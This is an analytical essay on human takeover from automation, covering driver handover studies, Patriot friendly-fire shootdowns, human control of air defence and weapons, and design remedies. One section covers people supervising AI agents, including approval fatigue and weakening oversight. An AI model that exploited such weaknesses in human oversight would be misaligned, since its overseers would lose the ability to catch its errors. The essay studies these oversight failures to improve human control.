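The experiment may understate the problem in one respect. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator who receives the munition's guess with the video has no earlier answer of her own to defend. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes, in its review of research on oversight, that people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its decision before forming their own.

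### Too much work at once

When a machine hands over control, the operator's workload rises suddenly. After having little to do, she has to find the right video feed, interpret the scene, recall the rules of engagement and respond. Bainbridge noted that something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. In a handover, she tends to be less skilled and busier. If her first action is clumsy, she also has to correct its effects.

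Whatever causes one handover can easily cause others. If a smoke screen interferes with one munition's camera, it may also interfere with the cameras of the four munitions nearby, and all five requests for human control will arrive within seconds of each other.

### What drivers can do in ten seconds

Researchers have measured planned handovers far more thoroughly in cars than in weapons. Some automated cars let drivers read or watch a film as long as they can take over on request. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to do so. On average, drivers intervened about 2.7 seconds after the request or the event that made a takeover necessary. The averages in individual studies ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds.

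Drivers took longer to take back control if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the car used a sound or vibration as well as a light, and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Individual times also varied more where the average was long, so a designer who has to allow for the slowest drivers needs to allow much more time than the average.

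A driver who steers or brakes after 2.7 seconds may still not have full control of the car. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a driving simulator and found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in their lane. They needed this long whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or because they had looked away from the road, although they steered more steadily during that time when the switches were regular.

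Drivers also need time to understand the traffic around them. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated the cars' speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

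United Nations Regulation 157 sets legal rules for such a handover. It covers cars that keep their lane and their distance by themselves, at first only up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is available. When it nears the limits of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car may start slowing to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may start at once.

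Ten seconds is ample for an average driver to grip the wheel and probably enough to see where the other cars are, but it is much too short for his steering to settle. The regulation can allow this because if the driver doesn't respond, for example because he has fallen asleep, the car stops and turns on its hazard lights. That default is tolerable in most traffic.

### Seventeen seconds

A target 10 km away that closes at 600 metres per second arrives in 10,000 / 600 ≈ 16.7 seconds. An air-defence crew cannot spend all of that on thinking. If *d* is the distance at which the radar detects the target, *d*₀ the closest distance at which the crew can safely destroy it and *v* its speed, the time left for a human decision is

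*t* = (*d* − *d*₀) / *v* − *s* − *i*

where *s* is the time the software needs to track the target and send a request, and *i* is the interceptor's flight time. Suppose that the crew must destroy the target at least 2 km away, and that *s* and *i* are 2 seconds each. The human then has 8,000 / 600 − 4 ≈ 9.3 seconds, a little less than a driver gets under Regulation 157. If the crew takes 6 seconds to answer on average, with the constant chance of a reply that the earlier examples assumed, about one request in five will still be unanswered when the time runs out.

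More warning would help, but it is hard to get. At this speed, every extra ten seconds requires the radar to detect the target 6 km further out, and a ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves when it is beyond the horizon.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Driver intervenes after a request, on average | about 2.7 seconds |
| Human decision in the air-defence example | about 9 seconds |
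| Person learns the positions of nearby cars | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Minimum wait under Regulation 157 | normally 10 seconds |
| Target travels 10 km at 600 metres per second | 16.7 seconds |
| Person judges the speeds of nearby cars | still improving at 20 seconds |
| Driver steers steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds |
| Operator of the munition over the barn has to answer | about 90 seconds |
| Plant operator gets a feel for the process before a shift | 15 to 30 minutes |

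The last row comes from Bainbridge, who noted that operators running a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the process was doing. She wrote that someone who has to act sooner can use only minimal information.

Taking back control of a weapon requires both physical control and enough understanding to judge an attack. A trained gunner could regain physical control in 2 or 3 seconds by pressing a button. In nine seconds, she might confirm that an object is too fast to be an airliner, but she could hardly find out whether a slower one is an airliner that has strayed off course unless she had already been following it. If she approves the attack because the software recommends it, she has formally taken over, but the decision is the one the software would have made without her.

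The operator of the munition over the barn has a minute and a half, ten times as long, but she has to answer a much broader question. Some of the information she needs is not in the video, so she may have to call a busy headquarters, and she has little time for that.

Bainbridge argued that a plant must respond automatically and reliably to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever that costs, and that nobody should build the plant if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, handing control to a human is no safeguard in the fastest engagements. An air-defence crew in such an engagement has to make most decisions before the target appears, such as which areas of the sky the weapon may fire into.

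### People who supervise AI agents

Office workers who use AI agents now face a slower version of the same problem. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running code or sending messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before certain steps, much as an autonomous weapon would refer a target to a human operator.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, users who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In research they cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. The programmers grew distant from code they still had to review and found even simple problems hard to fix.

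Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, and some of their evidence comes from programmers describing their own work. But programmers can usually pause an agent and read for an hour. If they stop checking anyway, time pressure cannot be the only reason oversight weakens.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which poor oversight affects how developers train later models. The same could happen with a weapon trained to defer some decisions to a human. Suppose an operator approves almost everything the software proposes. The army seldom finds out what a target really was, so it records her approvals as correct decisions. The software would then appear to be right nearly every time, and the next version would refer fewer cases to her.

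### How far do drivers resemble weapon crews?

Most of the precise times come from drivers, and weapon crews differ from them in ways that could make the results better or worse.

Training favours the crew. A driver may never have practised a takeover and may be reading a novel when the request comes. A gunner on watch has rehearsed the procedure and expects to use it. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' finding that a single earlier takeover made drivers faster suggests that rehearsal helps, at least with speed. (How much training and better displays can achieve is a separate question.)

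Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The paper's cases include airline pilots and US Army and Navy air defence, the field in which Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Training can add to the problem if it teaches a crew that the system is nearly always right.

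Drivers probably also perform better in simulators than they would on the road, because they know they are in an experiment and can guess that something will soon go wrong. A gunner may sit through a hundred quiet watches, which is closer to the conditions in which vigilance fails.

The driver has other advantages over the munition's operator. He is in the scene he has to judge, with a wide view of the road, and can feel the car move. The operator is remote, sees a small, delayed picture, and may have five other munitions to supervise. The driver's task is to avoid hitting things, which most adults have practised for years. Few operators will have had much practice at weighing the lives of people beside a barn against the value of destroying a vehicle.

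The evidence from driving is fairly reassuring for a munition that can safely break off its attack, much as a car can usually stop, because a slow takeover would lead to little worse than a missed target. It is much less reassuring for a ship under missile attack, which cannot safely hold fire.

Finally, an enemy can choose when to make an operator take over and can arrange the scene to deceive her, which other motorists don't do to a driver. An enemy might send 20 cheap decoys, one every few minutes, each just odd enough to trigger a request. If the twenty-first object is a real launcher, the operator will have correctly refused 20 requests and will have good reason to refuse again. If she has also learned to answer faster, she will spend less time looking at the picture.

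## What happened when military operators had to intervene?

Experiments suggest that people who have been watching a machine often struggle to take over from it, but few of those experiments involved weapon crews. The 2003 invasion of Iraq provided evidence about such crews when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Soldiers were at the controls both times. British and American investigators examined what the soldiers saw and did, and a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s explained why the soldiers' supervision of the system had failed.

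### A weapon with two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The computer classifies the objects the radar tracks and shows the results to the operators as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

A switch determines what the operators have to do next. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, the psychologist mentioned above, who worked for the Army Research Laboratory, describes both modes and adds that an operator can also abort a missile in flight. Switching to automatic mode therefore moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, and makes Patriot an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer,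 Raytheon, has nevertheless described the system as having a "man-in-the-loop (human) override".

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Operators also had few ways to influence an engagement once it had begun in automatic mode. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use this mode.

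That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with the results, although outside scientists disputed them. Hawley, who had read the research on automation, argued in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode. He wrote a working paper on the subject but did not persuade the Army, which later reduced both its crews' experience and their training.

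### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

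The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and by their failure to answer an IFF challenge. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

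Broad criteria also make a weapon less likely to refer a decision to a human, because an unusual object is more likely to meet them and be classified as an ordinary case. The Tornado met every criterion, so a Patriot programmed to refer only doubtful cases would probably have treated it as a clear one.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which may cover a longer stretch of the same events. The soldiers could see the symbol and the missing IFF reply, but not that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could send an encrypted IFF challenge but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted type that all coalition aircraft used.

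The crew also had little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was choosing targets. The inquiry concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a wider picture of the airspace.

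They didn't need to identify the object, however. If they had waited a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have felt very dangerous to people who believed that a missile was about to hit them. Their training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats but not false alarms.

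Sources leave some doubt about what the crew had to do to fire. The Ministry of Defence writes that they launched the missile, which suggests they actively chose to fire. Hawley implies that Patriot units were in automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew may just have let the launch go ahead. Either way, they accepted the computer's classification. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

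### A second look that fired the missile

A human who intervenes too late to prevent a weapon's first mistake may still prevent later ones. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage a failing weapon can do depends partly on how long the failure lasts before a human corrects it. If a faulty weapon can attack once every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to stop it, it can make about six attacks. If the weapon must wait for approval before each attack, the supervisor has a chance to stop it before the first.

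Patriot's commanders tried to create such a pause after the loss of the Tornado. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, Hawley writes. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave commanders the second look they wanted while keeping the speed of automatic mode.

According to Central Command's account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq on 2 April, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of the jets to its command centre as an incoming missile, and the centre labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident,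 and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. One of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Hawley describes the order differently. He says the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, said "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

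Hawley also says there was no missile on the radar, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, looked for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. According to Central Command's summary, however, operators mistook the plane for a missile. The summary doesn't explain how. The full investigations are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right, though Hawley had the advantage of working on the Army's review of the human side of both incidents.

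If he is right, the commanders had put a human in the loop and the arrangement still failed, because the command that released the weapon sounded like one that prepared it. A person acted in time and with authority, but the action had an unintended effect.

The second battery's report shows how agreement can mislead people. Suppose, for illustration, that a radar shows a track for 90% of real missiles and has a 1% chance of showing a false track when there is no missile. One report is then 90 times as likely if there is a missile as if there isn't. If the two radars make errors independently, a pair of reports is 90 × 90 = 8,100 times as likely. But if both radars always succeed or fail together, the second report adds nothing and the figure stays at 90. An operator who sees two batteries agree can't quickly tell which figure applies.

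An operator can abort a missile in flight, so there was one more chance to intervene. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so, holding that he had enough evidence to act. Hawley thought the board's judgment was hindsight. According to The Washington Post, Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

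It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The two wrongful engagements amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements that US Patriot units made in all. A crew that heard only the first figure would have good reason to trust the machine.

Both percentages are correct, but the second is the one that matters to someone looking at a missile symbol. A "missile" label is less reliable when there are fewer real missiles, though the label looks the same. If an enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, about 0.2% of its engagements would have been wrong. The Board similarly wrote that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match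 for this war.

An 18% chance of error is well over the 5% threshold for referral in the earlier example of Chow's rule. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate, and the crew might not have been able to answer a referral in time. But a weapon that estimated its confidence from the flight profile alone would not have referred the decision to them.

The Board named two other weaknesses. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Major air-defence systems also failed to share and match what they were tracking, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". An Army briefing called for air-defence controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also said that Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles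 for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

The Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery did. It also expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at once, which is when operators have the least time to use that control.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have caused. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

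### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to get soldiers to be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried that they did not take in what their screens showed and trusted the automation absolutely.

Hawley's team spent months reading the investigators' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions that others had made years before. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Hardly anyone had worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether a person could do them or how to train someone for them.

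A series of operational tests had also shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it, so crews could go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. Its own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote drills over judgement and thought the crews' training too limited for such a lethal system.

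By this account, the soldiers did what the Army had prepared them to do. Supervisors can correct a machine only if they have some reason to suspect it, and these soldiers had been given almost none. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a "Catch-22" in the supervisor's role, in which people have to check a machine that supposedly does the job better than they do. Bainbridge found the same problem in industrial plants.

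They define positive human control as a decision to fire, or not to fire, based on conscious problem-solving rather than on going along with the machine's recommendation. Hawley reports that, in practice, officials would consider the requirement met if somebody was at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

This explanation calls for some caution. Hawley had been warning about automatic mode for over a decade, and being proved right may have made him more inclined to see the shootdowns as inevitable. Supervision was also only one of several safeguards that failed. The RAF inquiry found that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado from being classified as a missile, in which case even an inattentive crew would have done no harm. But Hawley's account fits what the inquiry found independently about the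 crew's training, and a senior investigator told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

The Army later accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had never seen.

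### When the human is the one who is wrong

Both Patriot crews erred by accepting a machine's output. The crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, made a different error in 1988 when they shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. They acted on a reading of the combat system's data that did not match the data itself.

The earlier formula for the benefit of handover covers this case, because the benefit is negative when the human errs more often than the machine. If the machine gets 10% of 50 hard cases wrong and a frightened crew gets 30% wrong, the benefit of referring all 50 to the crew is 50 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −10. Handover therefore adds ten errors, even though a qualified person answered every request.

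*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents. A crew can misread accurate data because of how the system presents them, so the fault may not lie only with the crew. The same work describes the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain* with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software.

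Human and machine error rates are harder to compare because the operator's error rate depends partly on the machine, which supplies the display, the label and often the only information available. A better-informed crew on the *Vincennes* might have done better than the ship's combat system, and the Patriot crews might have done better with a screen that showed why the computer had chosen its symbol.

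### Has human control become nominal?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, think these cases are part of a pattern. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examines failures in which such systems brought down aircraft, including the Patriot shootdowns, Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on 8 January 2020.

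They argue that in some situations human control over these weapons has become effectively meaningless. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast, their tasks are too complex and the demands on the operators are too great. Control has also come to mean less over time, as each new automated function has left the operator with less to decide. They call the resulting role "minimal but impossibly complex".

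Real control, they say, requires an operator to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choices instead of trusting them too much, and to abort the attack. The Patriot crews could abort an attack but lacked much of the rest. The tactical director was not thinking about what "ready" would do, the crew that shot down the Tornado could see little of the airspace, and the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

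This list requires more than a stop button, and the Patriot record supports it. The wider claim is harder to prove. Bode and Watts chose their four studies because something had gone badly wrong, so the studies cannot show how often control is meaningful in ordinary use. A catalogue of features shows what a system can do by itself but not how well its crew supervises it. Bode and Watts also favour a treaty that requires meaningful human control, and a reader who doubts the need for one may see the same failures as reasons for better IFF and tighter criteria.

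Bode and Watts fear that decades of using air-defence systems have made a small human role seem normal, a concern that doesn't depend on how common the failures are. At least 89 countries' armed forces use these systems, which have seldom featured in debates about autonomous weapons because people assume that humans control them adequately. If Bode and Watts are right, a government could promise to keep a human in control of its future weapons and mean only what the Army meant by that in 2003.

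### The officer who did not believe the computer

Supporters of human intervention most often cite a success, the 1983 Soviet false alarm in which the officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an attack. In their Lieber Institute article, Jensen and Sharp write that he could lawfully have passed the computer's warning up the chain of command, and that he considered information the computer could not take into account.

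Petrov doubted the computer, unlike the Patriot crews. His case is good evidence that a person with independent knowledge can catch an error that a machine reports with high confidence.

Petrov's case is weak evidence for handover. The computer never signalled that it needed help, and Petrov had no control to take back because assessing the warning was already his job. He had not been doing something else while software ran Soviet defences, so he did not have to rebuild his understanding of events from nothing.

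Petrov's role was more like approving an attack than taking over from a machine. A warning went further only if he passed it on, so his hesitation stopped the process, at least for a time. If the operator of a Patriot battery in automatic mode hesitates, the missile launches anyway. To save an aircraft, she would have to turn her doubt into a decision and act on it within seconds.

If the attack had been real, the default would have worked against Petrov, because an officer who withholds a true warning can leave his country unable to respond, just as a ship's crew that holds fire can lose the ship. Petrov was right, but we can't tell from one case how often officers in his position would refuse correctly. It is also uncertain what would have happened if he had reported an attack, since his superiors might also have doubted it.

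### The interventions that nobody recorded

Accidents leave wreckage and bereaved families, and they lead to inquiries, but when an operator stops a wrongful attack, there may be nothing to investigate. Armed forces also have reasons not to disclose that their weapons nearly attacked the wrong target. Petrov's decision became known only after the Cold War. According to Hawley, there were several anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode almost fired on friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. If crews prevented any of those attacks, these reports are the only evidence.

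This makes it impossible to calculate how good the Patriot crews of 2003 were at catching errors. Let *c* be the number of occasions on which they correctly refused to fire at a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled a missile. They failed to do so twice, so the share of errors they caught is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + 2)

*g* is zero if the crews caught none of the computer's errors, 50% if they caught two, and 98% if they caught 98, which would make them excellent supervisors who failed twice. The published inquiries are compatible with all three. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the campaign, but its public summary gives no figures for how often the computer mislabelled one and doesn't describe what the crew did about it.

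The choice of which incidents to investigate can also make human control look better than it was. When Patriots fired at the nine real missiles, an operator who had accepted every label without looking would have got the same result as one who had checked each track carefully. Militaries don't convene boards of inquiry after successful interceptions to find out whether the operator was paying attention.

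## Can design and training make takeover reliable?

The Patriot crews of 2003 had displays that didn't show the computer's reasons and training that taught them to trust it, and an army can change both. Designers have also proposed keeping operators more involved between emergencies, so that they have less to catch up on when a weapon hands over control. Most of these remedies use some of the time or staff that autonomy was supposed to save.

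### Leave the choice to the operator

The simplest remedy is to automate less. In the 1995 route-choosing experiment, people recovered better from a failure when the system had left part of the decision to them. The U.S. Air Force scientists' guideline, drawn from research of this kind, is to automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that meets the mission's objectives. They recommend improving the displays and controls first, which may reduce the workload enough to make further automation unnecessary.

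The scientists also preferred that software gather information or carry out orders, rather than generate options or choose between them. In the case of the munition over the barn, the software would fly the aircraft and mark vehicles and people on the video, and the operator would decide whether to attack. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that operators of reconnaissance drones similarly wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the steering to the machine.

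But the operator then decides on every attack, so she is in the loop throughout and there is no handover. The weapon also can't attack when the link fails. Partial automation can also mislead people about what the machine is doing. Puscas cites preliminary research on cars that found a danger zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is more automated than it is. An operator could similarly believe that her munition refers every scene with people in it to her, when it refers only those with people within fifty metres of the vehicle.

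### Hand tasks back regularly

Adaptive automation, a form of adjustable autonomy, can periodically return tasks that the machine could continue doing, to maintain the person's skills and understanding. It can do this on a schedule, in response to an event or when the person shows signs of losing track of the situation. Researchers simulating air traffic control have used eye movements to measure mental workload, but Puscas describes military use of such data as largely exploratory.

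The benefit depends on how much skill the practice restores. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, loss of practice cut the errors that handover avoided from 15 to 7.5. Suppose the weapons now return one in ten of the 950 ordinary targets to the operator, who gets 5% of them wrong, compared with 1% for the software. This adds

95 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 3.8 errors

If the practice fully restores her skill on the hard cases, the army avoids 7.5 errors there and makes 3.7 fewer errors overall. If it restores less than about half of the lost benefit, the army makes more errors than it would without the practice. Using recorded targets would avoid the extra errors that practice causes, but an operator may not try as hard if she can tell they are recordings.

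Smaller tasks may also help with vigilance. Puscas describes a British defence ministry report that suggests having operators search the display for defined objects, or explore boundaries and anomalies. Other designers would send messages prompting the operator to check the system's status. A search task, such as looking for people near vehicles, is probably better because it builds knowledge the operator will need in a handover, whereas she can acknowledge a message without looking at anything else.

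### A testbed with a few early results

Experiments in the STAR-SKY simulator could eventually show whether adaptive automation works in air combat. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, describe the simulator as a testbed and report averages from a pilot study. They work at Thales (a French defence company), the research centre of the French air force academy, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

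Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter, strike ground targets, refuel in flight and avoid missiles and no-fly zones. They fly without help, with a simple autopilot they can switch on, or with an AI that recommends taking over altitude and heading, which they can accept or refuse. Sensors record their heart rate, breathing and brain activity.

| Average | No help | Autopilot | AI recommends taking over |
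|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues' conclusion that dynamic allocation improves performance and reduces mental demand is too strong for their data. They don't report the number of participants or any test of statistical significance, and the averages are consistent with as few as eight flights per condition, with 8, 3 and 2 missed strikes out of 24. They also list the flights in the same order in both rounds, with the AI last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

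Even a larger study of this design would provide little evidence about handover to a human, because the AI took flying tasks from the pilot. Nobody had to take over from failed software or judge a target that the software couldn't. The testbed is therefore mainly a method so far, and it has produced no evidence on whether people can reliably take over a targeting decision.

### Show what the machine is doing

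The U.S. Air Force guidelines call for a display that shows the software's goals and assumptions, its current and planned actions, and how much confidence to place in its data and algorithms. They also recommend having few operating modes and making the current one obvious. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, a warning that any launcher brought to "ready" would fire automatically might have saved the pilot. A predictive display can compensate for the communication delay in controlling remote aircraft.

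Puscas cites studies in which people performed better, including when they took over, if they had information about the system's uncertainty. But a single number can be hard to use. She asks whether a displayed 87% probability that something is a legitimate target is enough, and what the other 13% means.

Under Chow's rule, whether a 13% chance of error calls for a handover depends on penalties that the operator cannot see. With the penalties used earlier, it does, because the threshold is 5%. Raising the penalty for a handover from 5 to 20 would move the threshold above 13%. The percentage also does not show whether the alternative is an empty lorry or a school bus. The word "legitimate" mixes identifying the object with a legal judgement that the software may be unable to make. A more useful request would give the most likely alternatives and the reason for asking, such as "launcher or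 farm vehicle; people nearby".

Each addition gives the operator more to read in her ninety seconds, but removing information isn't always better. Puscas notes that many specialists think a simple screen hides a system's complexity from its users without reducing it. The U.S. Air Force guidelines also warn against highlighting parts of a scene unless the highlighting is highly reliable. If the software draws a box around the vehicle, the operator may not notice the people outside it.

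### Criticise the operator's plan

To reduce automation bias, the U.S. Air Force scientists prefer to let the person decide first and then have the software check the plan for problems, for example by running fast simulations. They report that this works much better than having the software recommend an action, because the software's output comes too late to bias the person's first judgement. At the barn, the operator might select "attack" and then see "nine people within fifty metres".

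Criticism can still cause mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn's participants sometimes switched answers even after committing to one. Suppose an operator gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the software flags 60 of those and 45 correct ones. If she corrects all 60 errors but also changes a third of the 45 correct decisions, she ends up with 40 + 15 = 55 errors instead of 100, but the software caused 15 of them.

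The method also takes time, since she has to form a plan, read the objection and reconsider. Ninety seconds may be enough, but the nine seconds in the air-defence example would not be. Criticism can correct a hasty decision, but it does little to help her understand the scene, which she has to do before she can plan.

### Warn earlier

The munition could alert its operator when people start walking towards the vehicle, instead of waiting until they reach it, but early warnings are less certain. Suppose that three in four late warnings lead to a real decision, but only one in four early ones do. To catch 15 real cases an hour, the operator would have to handle 20 late warnings or 60 early ones. At 90 seconds each, she can handle only 40 an hour.

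A two-stage warning could solve this. If a short notice such as "watch feed 4" takes ten seconds, 60 notices an hour would take 10 minutes. The 15 real decisions would take another 22.5 minutes, so she would be busy for just over half the time. She would also have seen the scene before she had to make each decision.

A warning can also propose a response, though any warning helps only if someone is able to respond. Airliners, for example, carry a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and recommends a manoeuvre, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

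### The jet that pulls itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives 28 seconds as the time a pilot is incapacitated after such a blackout, which is far longer than this pilot had to recover.

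The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system has to act while a recovery is still possible, so it isn't enough to check that the aircraft is above the ground. As a simplification, an aircraft that descends at speed *v* and can accelerate upwards at *a* loses *v*²/(2*a*) in height before it levels out. If it needs *t* seconds to roll level and must stay a distance *b* above the ground, the last safe height to begin is

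*h* = *b* + *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If an aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second, it loses 200 metres during a one-second roll and another 500 metres while an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared stops the descent. To leave a 50-metre margin, the system must act at 750 metres.

According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), the designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system therefore waits until a pilot would already have pulled up. This avoids needless interruptions, which might lead pilots to switch it off. In one study of such a system, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots do so.

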